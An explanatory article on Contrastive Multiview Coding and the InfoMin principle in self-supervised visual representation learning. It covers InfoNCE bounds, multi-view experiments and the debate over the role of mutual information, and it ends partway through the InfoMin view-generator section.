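# Contrastive Multiview Coding and the InfoMin principle: Phillip Isola and Yonglong Tian on learning from several views

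## Learning from unlabelled images before June 2019

Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC) is a method for training a neural network on unlabelled images. The InfoMin principle is a later account of what kind of training material such methods need. Yonglong Tian, Dilip Krishnan and Phillip Isola introduced CMC in *Contrastive Multiview Coding* (2019). Tian and Isola were then at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Krishnan was at Google Research. Tian posted the first version online on 13 June 2019, and the computer vision conference ECCV published the paper in 2020. The same three researchers, with Chen Sun, Ben Poole and Cordelia Schmid, proposed the InfoMin principle in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Sun was at Google and Brown University, and Poole and Schmid were at Google Research.

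Both papers are about views, which are partial or altered versions of a scene, such as its brightness without its colour, its depth map, or a random crop of the photograph. Two views of a street with a dog in it differ in many details, but the dog is usually in both. The hope is that a network trained to find what the views have in common will learn about dogs and streets and ignore the noise in the camera's sensor. By 2019 most of the tools for trying this existed, and Isola had helped to build some of them.

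### Representations and how to test them

An encoder is a network that turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called a representation, for use in later "downstream" tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph. For years the standard way to get a good encoder was to train it on labelled images, but labelling costs money. In the university lecture *Contrastive and Self-Supervised Visual Representations*, Gokhale estimates that labelling a million images costs about $125,000 before overheads, assuming three annotators per image, each taking ten seconds and earning $15 an hour. Self-supervised learning avoids this cost by creating the training target from the data itself.

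Predicting the missing colours of a photograph is only a pretext for learning a representation, so researchers need another way to tell whether the representation is any good. They usually use linear evaluation on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They train the encoder without the labels, freeze it, and then train a linear classifier on the representations it produces for the labelled photographs. For each category, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it picks the category with the highest sum. Such a simple classifier can do little to separate the categories itself, so high accuracy means that the encoder has already separated them.

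Linear evaluation, which trains a linear classifier on a frozen encoder's features, can miss information that those features contain. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained an encoder on speech. A linear classifier on top of it identified 64.6% of speech sounds correctly, while a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same frozen encoder. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) saw no clear reason why features from one training task should be linearly separable for another, and they also scored their encoder by a vote among each test image's 200 nearest neighbours. Linear evaluation still became the field's standard test, and the CMC and InfoMin papers both report it.

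### Predicting one part of an image from another

In predictive learning, a network receives one view and has to reconstruct another, and the error is measured pixel by pixel in the output. For example, *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a network to colourise photographs. It used the Lab colour space, which stores a picture as one lightness channel (L) and two colour channels (a and b), and the network predicted ab from L. The correct ab values are already in every colour photograph, so nobody has to label the training data.

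An apple may be red, green or yellow. A colourisation network that minimises squared error will predict the average of the plausible colours, which tends to be greyish. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the colour plane into 313 bins and had the network output a probability for each bin at each pixel, with extra weight on rare colours. Predicting that a school bus is probably yellow requires recognising the bus, and the frozen network did well on linear evaluation against the other self-supervised methods of its day. But because its input was grey, its representation could contain only the colour information that can be inferred from lightness.

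Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) removed the handicap in a second paper, *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, which they posted in November 2016 and published the following year. They split the network into two halves, one predicting ab from L and the other predicting L from ab, and concatenated the halves' outputs to form the full representation. Together the halves receive the whole image, but neither can succeed by copying its input. An ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs an image from itself, can come close to doing so. On ImageNet, with a linear classifier on the fifth layer, the split-brain network scored 32.8%, while the autoencoder scored 11.5%, below the 14.1% of a network with random weights. The same architecture trained on labels reached 50.5%.

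The split-brain network's two opposite tasks contributed to its performance, beyond the benefit of combining two networks. A joined pair of networks that both predicted colour from lightness scored 30.9% on the third layer, where the split-brain network did best with 35.4%. "Split-Brain Autoencoders" also tested splits in the RGB and YUV colour spaces, and found that separating lightness (L) from colour (ab) worked best. CMC kept this split and still gave each part its own half of the network, but changed the task.

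Predicting binned colours avoids averaging at a single pixel, but the total error is still a sum over pixels, each judged separately. Tian and colleagues point out that such losses treat the pixels of the second view as independent given the first view, which limits how well they can capture structure across the image. Van den Oord and colleagues objected that a network that has to reproduce every detail of a picture uses most of its capacity on information the downstream task will never need. A picture may hold thousands of bits of information, whereas picking one category out of 1,024 takes ten.

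### Matching pairs instead of painting pixels

Contrastive methods instead train the network to encode both views and match those that belong together. Two views of the same scene form a positive pair, and views of two different scenes form a negative pair. Training pulls the representations of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. The error is measured between representations, so the network does not have to generate pixels. Contrastive losses were well over a decade old by 2018, but three papers from that year supplied most of what CMC built on. They differ mainly in what they use as the two views.

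In Instance Discrimination, the method of Wu and colleagues, the views are two random alterations of one photograph, such as different crops. The idea came from noticing that a classifier trained on labels, when shown a leopard, also gives high scores to *jaguar* and *cheetah* and a very low one to *bookcase*, although the labels don't say which classes look alike. Wu and colleagues took this to the extreme by treating every image as its own class. Because a normal classifier is unwieldy with 1.2 million classes, they replaced its weights with a memory bank that held the most recent 128-number representation of every training image, and compared each new representation with a random sample of the stored ones.

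Accuracy depended heavily on the size of that sample. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 42.5% with one negative per positive and 80.4% with 4,096. Comparing against all 49,999 other images raised it only to 80.8% and took far more computation. CMC also adopted the memory bank, although the stored representations are always slightly out of date.

Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), by van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind, uses the past and future of a sequence as its two views. To make a sequence from an image, they cut it into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches, encoded each patch, and summarised the patches from the top down with a second network. They then used the summary to pick out the true patches, up to five rows further down, from among decoys. On speech, they varied how far ahead the network had to predict. Accuracy at identifying speech sounds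 was 28.5% when it predicted two steps ahead, 64.6% with twelve, and 63.8% with sixteen. Neighbouring moments of sound resemble each other in trivial ways, so matching them teaches the network little. This was an early sign that the same method can give a poor or a good representation depending on how much its two views share, which became the subject of the InfoMin paper.

### Mutual information and InfoMax

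How much two views share has a standard measure. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, give the usual definition:

$$I(v_1;v_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(v_1,v_2)}{p(v_1)\,p(v_2)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would by chance. If the variables are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. If two fair coins always land the same way, their mutual information is log 2, which is one bit or, with natural logarithms, 0.69 nats.

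In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed InfoMax, the principle that a representation should keep as much information about its input as possible. This is not enough on its own to make a representation useful, because the raw pixels, or any reversible scrambling of them, keep all the information but are of little use to a linear classifier. The encoder also needs some constraint that limits or guides what it keeps.

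Deep InfoMax, the third of the 2018 methods, uses locality to influence what the encoder keeps. In *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) used an encoder's input and output as the two views. In practice, they paired the summary vector for a whole image with a grid of features from an earlier layer of the same network, and formed negative pairs using the grid of another image. They found that maximising information about the complete image was often not enough for classification. Their better version maximises the average information between the summary and each patch separately. Noise in one corner of a photograph carries no information about the other patches, so a summary of limited size scores higher on this average by encoding what many patches have in common.

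Tschannen and colleagues showed that all of these methods fit one template. Each method encodes two views of an image, $v_1$ and $v_2$, separately as $z_1$ and $z_2$, and maximises the mutual information $I(z_1;z_2)$. This quantity cannot exceed the information that $z_1$ and $z_2$ together carry about the full image, so it is a lower bound on the InfoMax objective. It also cannot exceed $I(v_1;v_2)$, because an encoder can discard shared information but cannot create it. The choice of views therefore limits how much information the two representations can share.

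### The InfoNCE loss and its ceiling

Mutual information between images is very hard to compute, since nobody knows the probabilities in the formula. CPC's answer was a loss that needs only samples. Take one view $v_1$ and $K$ candidates for its partner. One candidate, $v_2^1$, is the true partner and the other $K-1$ come from other scenes. Give each pairing a score $s$, turn the scores into probabilities, and penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the probability on the true partner:

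$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(v_1,v_2^1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(v_1,v_2^j)}}\right]$$

This is the contrastive loss, or InfoNCE. CMC, like Instance Discrimination, scores two representations by their cosine similarity (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) divided by a constant called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates small differences in similarity.

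Van den Oord and colleagues linked the loss to mutual information through Bayes' rule. The best possible guesser gives each candidate a probability proportional to $p(v_2|v_1)/p(v_2)$, and this ratio is the same fraction whose average logarithm defines mutual information. Training on the matching game therefore pushes $e^s$ towards that ratio, up to a constant factor. It follows that

$$I(v_1;v_2)\;\geq\;\log K-\mathcal{L}\;=\;I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$$

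Their own derivation contains an approximation. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives a cleaner one. Replacing the unknown $p(v_2|v_1)$ in the definition of mutual information with any other distribution cannot increase the result. The 2021 derivation uses $p(v_2)$ multiplied by $K$ times the probability that the matching game assigns to $v_2$, averaged over random draws of the other candidates. Moving that average outside the logarithm cannot increase the value either, and this gives the lower bound $\log K-\mathcal{L}$.

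Suppose there are four candidates, with cosine similarities of 0.9 for the true partner and 0.1 for each of the others, and a temperature of 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives scores of 1.8 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 6.05 and 1.22, so the true partner gets a probability of 6.05 / (6.05 + 3 × 1.22), or about 0.62. The loss is the negative log of this probability, 0.4736. If that were the average over the whole data set, the bound would be log 4 − 0.4736 = 0.91 nats. An encoder that scored all four candidates alike would give the true partner a probability of 1/4, a loss of log 4 and a bound of zero. At a temperature of 0.07, the value used in both Instance Discrimination and CMC, the same similarities would give the true partner a probability above 99.99% and a bound of almost exactly 1.39 nats.

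It could go no higher. A probability is at most 1, so the loss is never negative, and $\log K-\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds $\log K$, however much the views really share. With a batch of 128 images, as in the experiments of Tschannen and colleagues, the ceiling is 4.85 nats. CMC used 16,384 negatives, which makes $K$ 16,385 and the ceiling about 9.7 nats. (The CMC paper writes the bound with the number of negatives alone in place of $K$; at this size the difference is less than a ten-thousandth of a nat.)

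Even when the ceiling is above the true value, the estimate falls short of it. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculated the shortfall for a perfect score function in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can reach only 1.19 bits with four candidates, which put the ceiling at exactly 2 bits, and 1.93 bits with 64 candidates. Adding more negatives narrows the gap, but no finite number eliminates it.

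## Contrastive Multiview Coding, June 2019 to March 2020

Split-brain autoencoders had shown that a picture's lightness and colour make a useful pair of views. CMC keeps the pair, but matches the two views instead of predicting one from the other, and extends the matching to any number of views. Tian and colleagues justify this with the hypothesis that the information worth keeping is what several views share. An autoencoder, by contrast, treats every bit of an image alike, whether it records a dog or thermal noise in the camera. People can see, hear and feel a dog, so its presence is good information. The camera's position is bad information because it barely affects how a scene sounds or feels.

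They call this a classic hypothesis and point to support for it in cognitive science. They define "good" loosely, counting a representation as good if it makes later tasks easier. Under this definition, the hypothesis can fail for a particular task, such as judging whether a tomato is ripe. Ripe and unripe tomatoes have the same shape, so a colour image shows ripeness but a depth map does not. Matching these two views therefore does not train the encoder to keep information about ripeness.

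In a short version of the paper for a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Tian and colleagues argued for using views that record different physical signals. Two crops from one camera contain the same kind of sensor noise, whereas a camera image and a microphone recording do not. Lightness and colour are a weaker example of different signals because software computes both from the same sensor readings.

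### Matching two views

CMC trains one encoder for lightness and one for colour with the InfoNCE loss, and scores each pair of representations by cosine similarity. The workshop version used a bilinear score, which combines the two representations through a matrix of learned weights. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so the encoders themselves must learn to produce similar representations for matching pairs.

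On their project page, Tian and colleagues illustrate the matching with fruit. Given the lightness of a strawberry photograph, the network should pick out the strawberry's colours and reject those of a photograph of blueberries. CMC also plays the game in reverse, starting from the strawberry's colours and choosing among lightness images, and adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(V_1,V_2)=\mathcal{L}_{V_1\to V_2}+\mathcal{L}_{V_2\to V_1}$$

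After training, a downstream task can use either encoder's representation or both joined together.

CMC draws its negatives at random from a memory bank, as Instance Discrimination did. Whenever a photograph comes up in training, CMC averages its new representation with the stored one. In a smaller test on 100 ImageNet categories, Tian and colleagues raised the number of negatives from 64 to 8,192. Accuracy climbed until about 4,096 negatives and then levelled off at around 60.3%. More negatives raise the upper limit of the information estimate, but they also increase the loss by making the matching harder, so the estimate itself may not rise.

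For small data sets they took negatives from a different source, using a method borrowed from Deep InfoMax. The method compares the final representation of one view with features at many positions in an earlier layer of the other view's encoder. Each position supplies a candidate, so a single batch contains plenty of negatives without a memory bank. This method is somewhat less accurate. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a linear classifier on the fifth layer scored 76.7% after this patch-based training and 83.3% after training with the memory bank.

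### Core view and full graph

With more than two views, there is a choice of which pairs to match. In the "core view" scheme, one view $V_1$ is matched with each of the others. In the "full graph" scheme, every view is matched with every other:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=\sum_{j=2}^{M}\mathcal{L}(V_1,V_j)\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_F=\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(V_i,V_j)$$

With four views, the core view scheme has three pairs and the full graph has six. The choice affects how much each piece of information counts. In the full graph, recognising a dog that appears recognisably in all four views helps with all six pairs, while information shared by only two views helps with one. Noise in the depth sensor appears in a single view and helps with none.

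| Number of the four views that share a factor | Full graph | Core view scheme, factor present in the core view | Core view scheme, factor missing from the core view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 pair | 1 pair | 0 pairs |
| Three | 3 pairs | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Four | 6 pairs | 3 pairs | (cannot occur) |

Both schemes give more weight to information that more views share, but the weight rises more steeply in the full graph, where a factor in $m$ views counts $m(m-1)/2$ times. The core view scheme leaves out anything missing from the core view, even if the other three views all share it. But it needs less computation, because ten views make nine pairs with a core view and 45 in the full graph. The full graph can also be used with missing data, because if a scene has no depth map, the pairs without depth are still usable.

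### Whether more views help

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of adding views using NYU-Depth-V2, a set of 1,449 labelled indoor images with depth maps. Starting with lightness as the core view, they added colour, then depth, then surface normals, which record the direction each surface faces. With lightness alone, the method reduces to Deep InfoMax. They then froze the lightness encoder and trained a decoder on its output to label each pixel by object type. The decoder's input always came from lightness alone, so the added views could help only by improving the encoder beforehand.

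Performance rose with each added view. With all four, the decoder labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 45.5% for a frozen encoder with random weights and 57.8% when the encoder and decoder trained together on the labels. CMC thus closed about 94% of the gap between the random encoder and the supervised one. On a stricter measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over categories, CMC scored 34.1%, the random encoder 21.4% and supervised training 35.9%, so CMC closed about 88% of the gap.

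The full graph did about as well as the core view scheme for lightness (57.0% pixel accuracy and 34.4% overlap), and it trained useful encoders for the other views at the same time. From colour alone, pixel accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 37.7% for a random encoder and 52.6% for a supervised one. From depth alone, CMC reached 59.4%, slightly above the supervised 59.1%, though supervised training on so few images is a modest baseline.

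The experiment changed both the number of views and their kind. Depth maps show where one object ends and another begins, which is most of what segmentation requires. Surface normals can be computed from depth, so the fourth view mainly gives more weight to geometry that the third already contained. Tian and colleagues saw a similar rise when they added the views in other orders, so depth alone cannot explain the whole trend. But they did not compare two views with four of the same kind.

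Later theory suggests this difference matters. In *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024), Shidani, Hjelm and colleagues proved that averaging the loss over all pairs, as the full graph does, gives the same lower bound on mutual information as a single pair. But averaging makes each training step more reliable by reducing the variance of the loss, which with four views is at most 39% of its value for one pair. The bounds are equal for interchangeable views, such as random crops of one photograph, where every pair has the same expected loss. Lightness, depth and surface normals are not interchangeable, so CMC's gains could come from steadier training, the particular information in the new views, or both.

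Shidani and colleagues also designed losses that match one view against all the others jointly, since several views together can carry more information about a scene than one. Networks trained with these losses for 128 passes through ImageNet, in batches of 256 images, outperformed networks trained with SimCLR, a two-view contrastive method from 2020, for 1,024 passes in batches of 4,096. The additional views were all random alterations of the same image, so this result is cleaner evidence than the NYU experiment that adding views helps, although it supports a different loss from CMC's.

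The video experiment in the CMC paper has the same ambiguity as the NYU one. Tian and colleagues took three views of each clip in UCF-101, a data set of 101 human actions: a frame, a neighbouring frame, and the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel) around the first frame. They based the pairs on the hypothesis that the human visual cortex has one stream for recognising objects and another for processing motion. Matching the frame with its neighbour represented the first stream, and matching it with the flow represented the second. They then used the trained weights to initialise a network that recognised actions from single frames.

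Starting from random weights, that network scored 48.2% on UCF-101. The frame-and-neighbour pair raised this to 55.3%, the frame-and-flow pair to 57.1%, and all three views to 59.1%, two percentage points above the better pair. A rival method, Cross and Learn, reached 58.7% with only frames and flow. On a second set of actions, HMDB-51, it scored 27.2% against 26.7% for three-view CMC. These results suggest that how a method uses its views may matter as much as adding another view.

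### Matching compared with predicting

CMC had outperformed split-brain autoencoders on lightness and colour, but this result might have been specific to colour. Tian and colleagues therefore returned to the NYU images and paired lightness with depth, surface normals, and the segmentation map in turn. For each pair, they trained two identical lightness encoders, one to predict the second view and one to match it. They then tested both encoders with a linear classifier on STL-10, whose photographs of animals and vehicles differ greatly from the indoor scenes used for training.

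| Second view, paired with lightness | Predictive, accuracy on STL-10 | Contrastive, accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| Surface normals | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Segmentation map | 57.7% | 59.2% |

A random encoder scored 25.2% and a supervised one 65.1%. Contrastive training won all three comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, so its advantage was not limited to colour. Most of the improvement over random weights, however, came with either method. (The segmentation maps are also labels, so that row compares the losses but is not an example of learning without labels.)

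Tian and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. First, predicting the second view pixel by pixel treats its pixels as independent, while matching does not. Second, they randomly cropped and shifted the two views before matching them, so the contrastive encoder could also learn which parts of a scene tend to occur together. If the second reason is correct, part of the gain comes from the cropping rather than the loss.

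The difference was larger when they trained on STL-10 itself with lightness and colour. Their reimplementation of the split-brain autoencoder scored 72.4% with a small two-layer classifier on its fifth layer, but only 63.2% on its seventh. Patch-based CMC scored 80.1% on both. The autoencoder's later layers may be less useful for recognising objects because it needs them to predict pixels, whereas CMC only has to match views.

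### The argument over mutual information

In the first version of the paper, posted on 13 June 2019, Tian and colleagues aimed for a representation that maximises mutual information between views "but is otherwise compact". On 31 July, Tschannen and colleagues posted experiments that count against the idea that CMC worked because it maximised mutual information. They named CMC as one of the methods built on that principle, though they tested the principle on simpler networks of their own.

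They cut images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set into top and bottom halves and trained two encoders to give matching halves a high score. A linear classifier then predicted the digit from the encoding of the top half. A linear classifier using the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85% of the time, and a small supervised network was right about 94% of the time.

In the first experiment the encoders were invertible, meaning that the original pixels can always be recovered from the output. The true mutual information between the two encoded halves therefore stayed the same throughout training. The linear classifier's accuracy and the InfoNCE estimate both rose during training, so an increase in mutual information cannot explain why the representation became more useful.

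The estimate can rise while the true value stays fixed because the score function is limited. Tschannen and colleagues used a bilinear score, which can detect a match only if the encoders lay out the shared information in a simple form. Training moves the information into that form, which also helps a linear classifier.

They also trained another invertible encoder of the same design to make the classifier's job as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on raw pixels, even though this encoder also preserved all the information.

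Tschannen and colleagues also varied the score function, and found that simple functions with looser bounds on mutual information could produce better features than more flexible functions with tighter bounds. On the InfoMax account, the tighter bounds should have produced better features. They also trained encoders of different designs until all reached the same mutual information estimate, and found that the design could affect accuracy more than the choice of estimator. Tests of score functions and encoder designs on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 led to similar conclusions.

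These results show that high mutual information is not sufficient for a good representation. They do not show that the information shared by the views is irrelevant, because Tschannen and colleagues varied the networks but kept the two views fixed. They proposed an alternative explanation based on metric learning, an older line of work that trains networks to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Metric learning describes what CMC does without reference to information, and CMC's cosine score is about as simple as a score function can be.

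Tian and colleagues added their own analysis of mutual information in the third version of the CMC paper, dated 21 October 2019. They gave no reason in the change log, and the final version does not cite the critique by Tschannen and colleagues, so the order of the dates is not evidence that one prompted the other. The two groups also ran opposite experiments, with Tian and colleagues varying the views.

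In their first test, Tian and colleagues used different colour spaces to split images into two views, such as lightness and colour in Lab, or red and green-blue in RGB. They estimated the mutual information between the views with MINE, which trains a separate neural network to do this, and measured the quality of the learned representations on STL-10. The less information the two views shared, the better the representation tended to be. The main exception was HSV, which separates hue, saturation and brightness. They suspected this was because hue is an angle, so its largest and smallest values represent nearly the same colour.

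The second test used two patches of 64 × 64 pixels from the same photograph, with the second patch a fixed distance down and to the right of the first. The distance ranged from 64 pixels, so that the patches never overlapped, to 384. On a small photograph, distant patches would always lie near the edges, so the test used high-resolution images to reduce this bias. Moving the patches apart reduced the information they shared, which improved accuracy up to a middle distance. Beyond that, accuracy fell.

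They explained the optimum by considering the two extremes. If the views share nothing, the network has nothing to learn, and if they share everything, it has no reason to discard noise and ends up as something like an autoencoder. They called this a "Goldilocks principle". The colour-space result fits the principle if all the colour splits shared too much, so that sharing less always helped. However, the test did not include splits that shared too little.

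In the final version of the paper, from December 2020, Tian and colleagues explicitly reject the InfoMax reading. They agree that maximising information between fixed views produces strong representations, but they attribute the method's effectiveness to discarding whatever the views do not share. The loss maximises the information that the representations have in common, while the choice of views limits what that information can include. Ideally, the views share the signal and have independent noise.

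The evidence for this account was still thin. Moving two patches apart changes what information they share as well as how much. Nearby patches may show the same fur, while distant ones may show only the same kind of scene. Changing the colour space also changes what each encoder receives as input. Mutual information between images is also very hard to estimate, so the horizontal axis of both plots is uncertain. Tian and colleagues concluded that the relationship between mutual information and quality was "meaningful but not direct", and left it to future research to select views that share only the relevant signal.

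## The InfoMin principle, May to December 2020

The CMC experiments suggested that two views can share too much or too little information, but did not show which information they should share. In May 2020 Tian and colleagues proposed that good views share everything the downstream task needs and nothing else, which they called the InfoMin principle. They presented it as a complement to InfoMax, since keeping more information helps only if the task uses it.

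Tian and Sun (2020), in *Understanding View Selection for Contrastive Learning*, explained the idea with patches from a photograph of a panda. If two patches share the same fine texture and colours, a network can use these as shortcuts to match them without learning anything about pandas. The best patches for recognising objects show different parts of the panda. Other tasks, such as telling morning from evening, need other views.

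### Sufficient and minimal encoders

The formal version starts with what an encoder keeps. Tian and colleagues call an encoder $f_1$ sufficient if its output carries as much information about the other view as its input did:

$$I(f_1(v_1);v_2)=I(v_1;v_2)$$

An encoder that copies every pixel is sufficient, so sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. A minimal sufficient encoder keeps the least information about its input, $I(f_1(v_1);v_1)$, of all sufficient encoders. If two views share a dog but not the grass behind it, this encoder keeps the dog and drops the grass.

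They define the best representation for a task in a similar way. If $x$ is the full image and $y$ is its label, the best representation predicts $y$ as well as $x$ does and contains as little else as possible. Statisticians call this a minimal sufficient statistic.

Training with the InfoNCE loss pushes an encoder towards sufficiency, because information shared between the views helps it match them. But the loss does not penalize keeping extra information, so it is an assumption that real encoders are minimal.

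### Proposition 3.1

For a known task, the proposition defines the best views as the solution to a constrained problem:

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

The constraint requires each view to contain as much information about the label as the full image does. Without it, two patches of unrelated noise would count as the best views, because they share no information. Given the best views, minimal sufficient encoders produce the best representation for the task.

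The core of the proof is that $I(v_1;v_2)$ cannot fall below $I(x;y)$. Both views come from $x$, so together they cannot reveal more about $y$ than $x$ does. The first view already reveals that much by itself. The second therefore adds nothing about the label to someone who has seen the first, which in symbols is $I(y;v_2|v_1)=0$. The information that $v_2$ carries about $v_1$ and $y$ together can be split in two ways:

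$$I(v_1;v_2)+I(y;v_2|v_1)=I(v_2;y)+I(v_1;v_2|y)$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the constraint makes the first term on the right equal to $I(x;y)$. This leaves

$$I(v_1;v_2)=I(x;y)+I(v_1;v_2|y)\;\geq\;I(x;y)$$

The term $I(v_1;v_2|y)$ is the information the views share beyond the label. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when the label accounts for everything the views have in common. Tian and colleagues give the example of pairing different images from the same class, such as two unrelated photographs of dogs. Supervised contrastive learning, which Tian, Isola and Krishnan had developed with others earlier in 2020, forms such pairs from labelled data.

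The lower limit divides pairs of views into three regimes. If $I(v_1;v_2)$ is less than $I(x;y)$, the views are missing information about the label. If it is greater, they share excess noise, which can make the downstream classifier generalise worse. At the sweet spot, $I(v_1;v_2)$, $I(v_1;y)$ and $I(v_2;y)$ all equal $I(x;y)$. Tian and colleagues expected a plot of accuracy against shared information to form an upside-down U. They described this curve as an upper limit, since two views can share the right amount of information without it being the information needed to predict the label.

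### Two limits of the proposition

Suppose every photograph has exactly one correct label, so that $y$ is a function of $x$. Then the label itself is an optimal view, because setting $v_1=v_2=y$ satisfies the constraint and the two views share exactly $I(x;y)$. But the proposition does not help anyone who has only unlabelled photographs. They can try to reduce what the views share, but they cannot check whether the views still contain the information needed to predict the label. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that when the task is unknown, reducing shared information may remove signal along with noise.

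The proof also assumes that some pair of views reaches the lower limit, which can fail when labels are uncertain. Let $x$ be a fair coin toss, recorded as one bit, and let $y$ be the same bit flipped 10% of the time. The uncertainty of a 10% flip is 0.47 bits, so $I(x;y)$ is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Any view that blurs $x$ contains less information about $y$ than $x$ does, so both views must determine $x$ exactly. They then share 1 bit, the least any permitted pair can share. By the definitions above, 0.47 bits of this is excess noise, but removing it would lose information about $y$.

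The proposition's conclusion still holds in this example. The encoder keeps the one bit of $x$, which is also the smallest representation that predicts $y$ as well as $x$ does. Something similar holds for a photograph that is 70% likely to show a wolf and 30% likely to show a husky. If two views keep all the information about the label, each must reveal those probabilities, not just one animal's name. So the proposition still identifies a good representation, but the sweet spot is not always at $I(x;y)$.

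### Equal amounts of information, different accuracy

Tian and colleagues repeated CMC's test with pairs of patches and again found that accuracy peaked at a middle distance, this time on two data sets. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020), also from May, reports a similar pattern for random alterations of photographs, with poor accuracy when the alterations hid very little or too much. Both results concern the amount of shared information, while a test with blurred images shows more clearly that the kind of information matters too.

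In that test, Tian and colleagues split each photograph into a blurred copy and the detail that the blur had removed:

$$v_1=\mathrm{Blur}(x,\sigma),\qquad v_2=x-v_1$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. With almost no blur, the first view is nearly the whole photograph and the second is nearly empty. With very heavy blur, the first view contains only smears of colour and the second contains almost everything else. The estimate of shared information, $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$, peaked between these extremes, at $\sigma=0.7$.

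Moving away from the peak in either direction reduced $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$, but accuracy on STL-10 rose as the blur increased to $\sigma=1.0$ and only then fell. When the blur decreased from $\sigma=0.7$, accuracy only fell. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ and train encoders of different quality. The encoders' inputs also change, as in the colour-space test, so this test does not isolate the effect of what the views share.

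### Digits, positions and backgrounds

To control what the views shared, Tian and colleagues built Colorful Moving-MNIST, a set of synthetic videos in which a handwritten digit drifts and bounces in front of a photograph. They could vary the digit, its position and the background separately. The first view was the video's first ten frames. The second was a single image based on the twentieth frame, in which they kept some of these factors and replaced the others at random. To match the position, the encoder had to extrapolate the digit's motion.

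After training, they froze the encoder and tested its representation on three tasks: naming the digit, naming the type of object in the background, and locating the digit. The first two tasks have ten classes each, so random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time.

| Factors the views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
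| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 pixels |
| Position and background | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| (Supervised training) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 pixels |

When the views shared only one factor, the encoder did best on the task that needed that factor. The error rate for identifying the digit was 16.8% when the views shared only the digit. It rose to 88.8%, about as bad as guessing, when they shared all three factors, including the background, even though the encoder could still have matched the views by digit.

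Tian and colleagues suggest that the encoder used the background as a shortcut. The ceiling on $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$, which is 4.85 nats for batches of 128 examples, makes this plausible. Knowing which of ten equally common digits appears provides at most 2.3 nats, which is not enough to pick the matching view out of 128. A distinctive background photograph can be enough on its own, which leaves the encoder little to gain from learning about digits.

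This is a stronger argument for removing unwanted information than the proposition provides. A sufficient encoder would have kept both the digit and the background, and the extra information would only have made the digit harder to classify. The actual encoder lost the digit altogether, so it was not sufficient. It doesn't seem minimal either, because when the views shared only position, the digit error was 57.9%, well below the error from guessing at chance, even though the digit didn't help match the views.

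Sharing less information was sometimes worse. Views that shared both the digit and its position gave a lower digit error (14.5%) than views that shared only the digit. Tian and colleagues guess that knowing where the digit is helped an imperfect encoder recognize it.

### Learning a colour space

Nobody can switch factors on and off in real photographs, so Tian and colleagues trained a network to make the views. This generator, $g$, converts an image's three colour channels into three new ones. The first new channel is one view, and the other two together are the second.

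The generator is invertible and transforms each pixel separately. In its simpler version, each step leaves some of the pixel's values unchanged and uses them to compute an amount to add to the others. Subtracting that amount undoes the step, so the three new channels together contain all the information in the original image.

With random weights, the generator usually increased $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ and reduced accuracy. As a check, the researchers transformed only the second view, which in theory leaves the shared information unchanged. Both $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ and accuracy stayed almost the same, so scrambling the colour values was not harmful in itself.

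They then trained the generator against two encoders:

$$\min_g\max_{f_1,f_2} I_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(g(x)_1;\,g(x)_{2,3}\big)$$

The encoders learn to match the two views, while the generator learns to make matching difficult. In a semi-supervised version, two classifiers, each given one view, also learn to classify the object using a small number of labelled images. The generator is trained to make their task easier too, which stands in for the constraint in the proposition. Tian and colleagues then froze the generator, reset the encoders and retrained them without labels.

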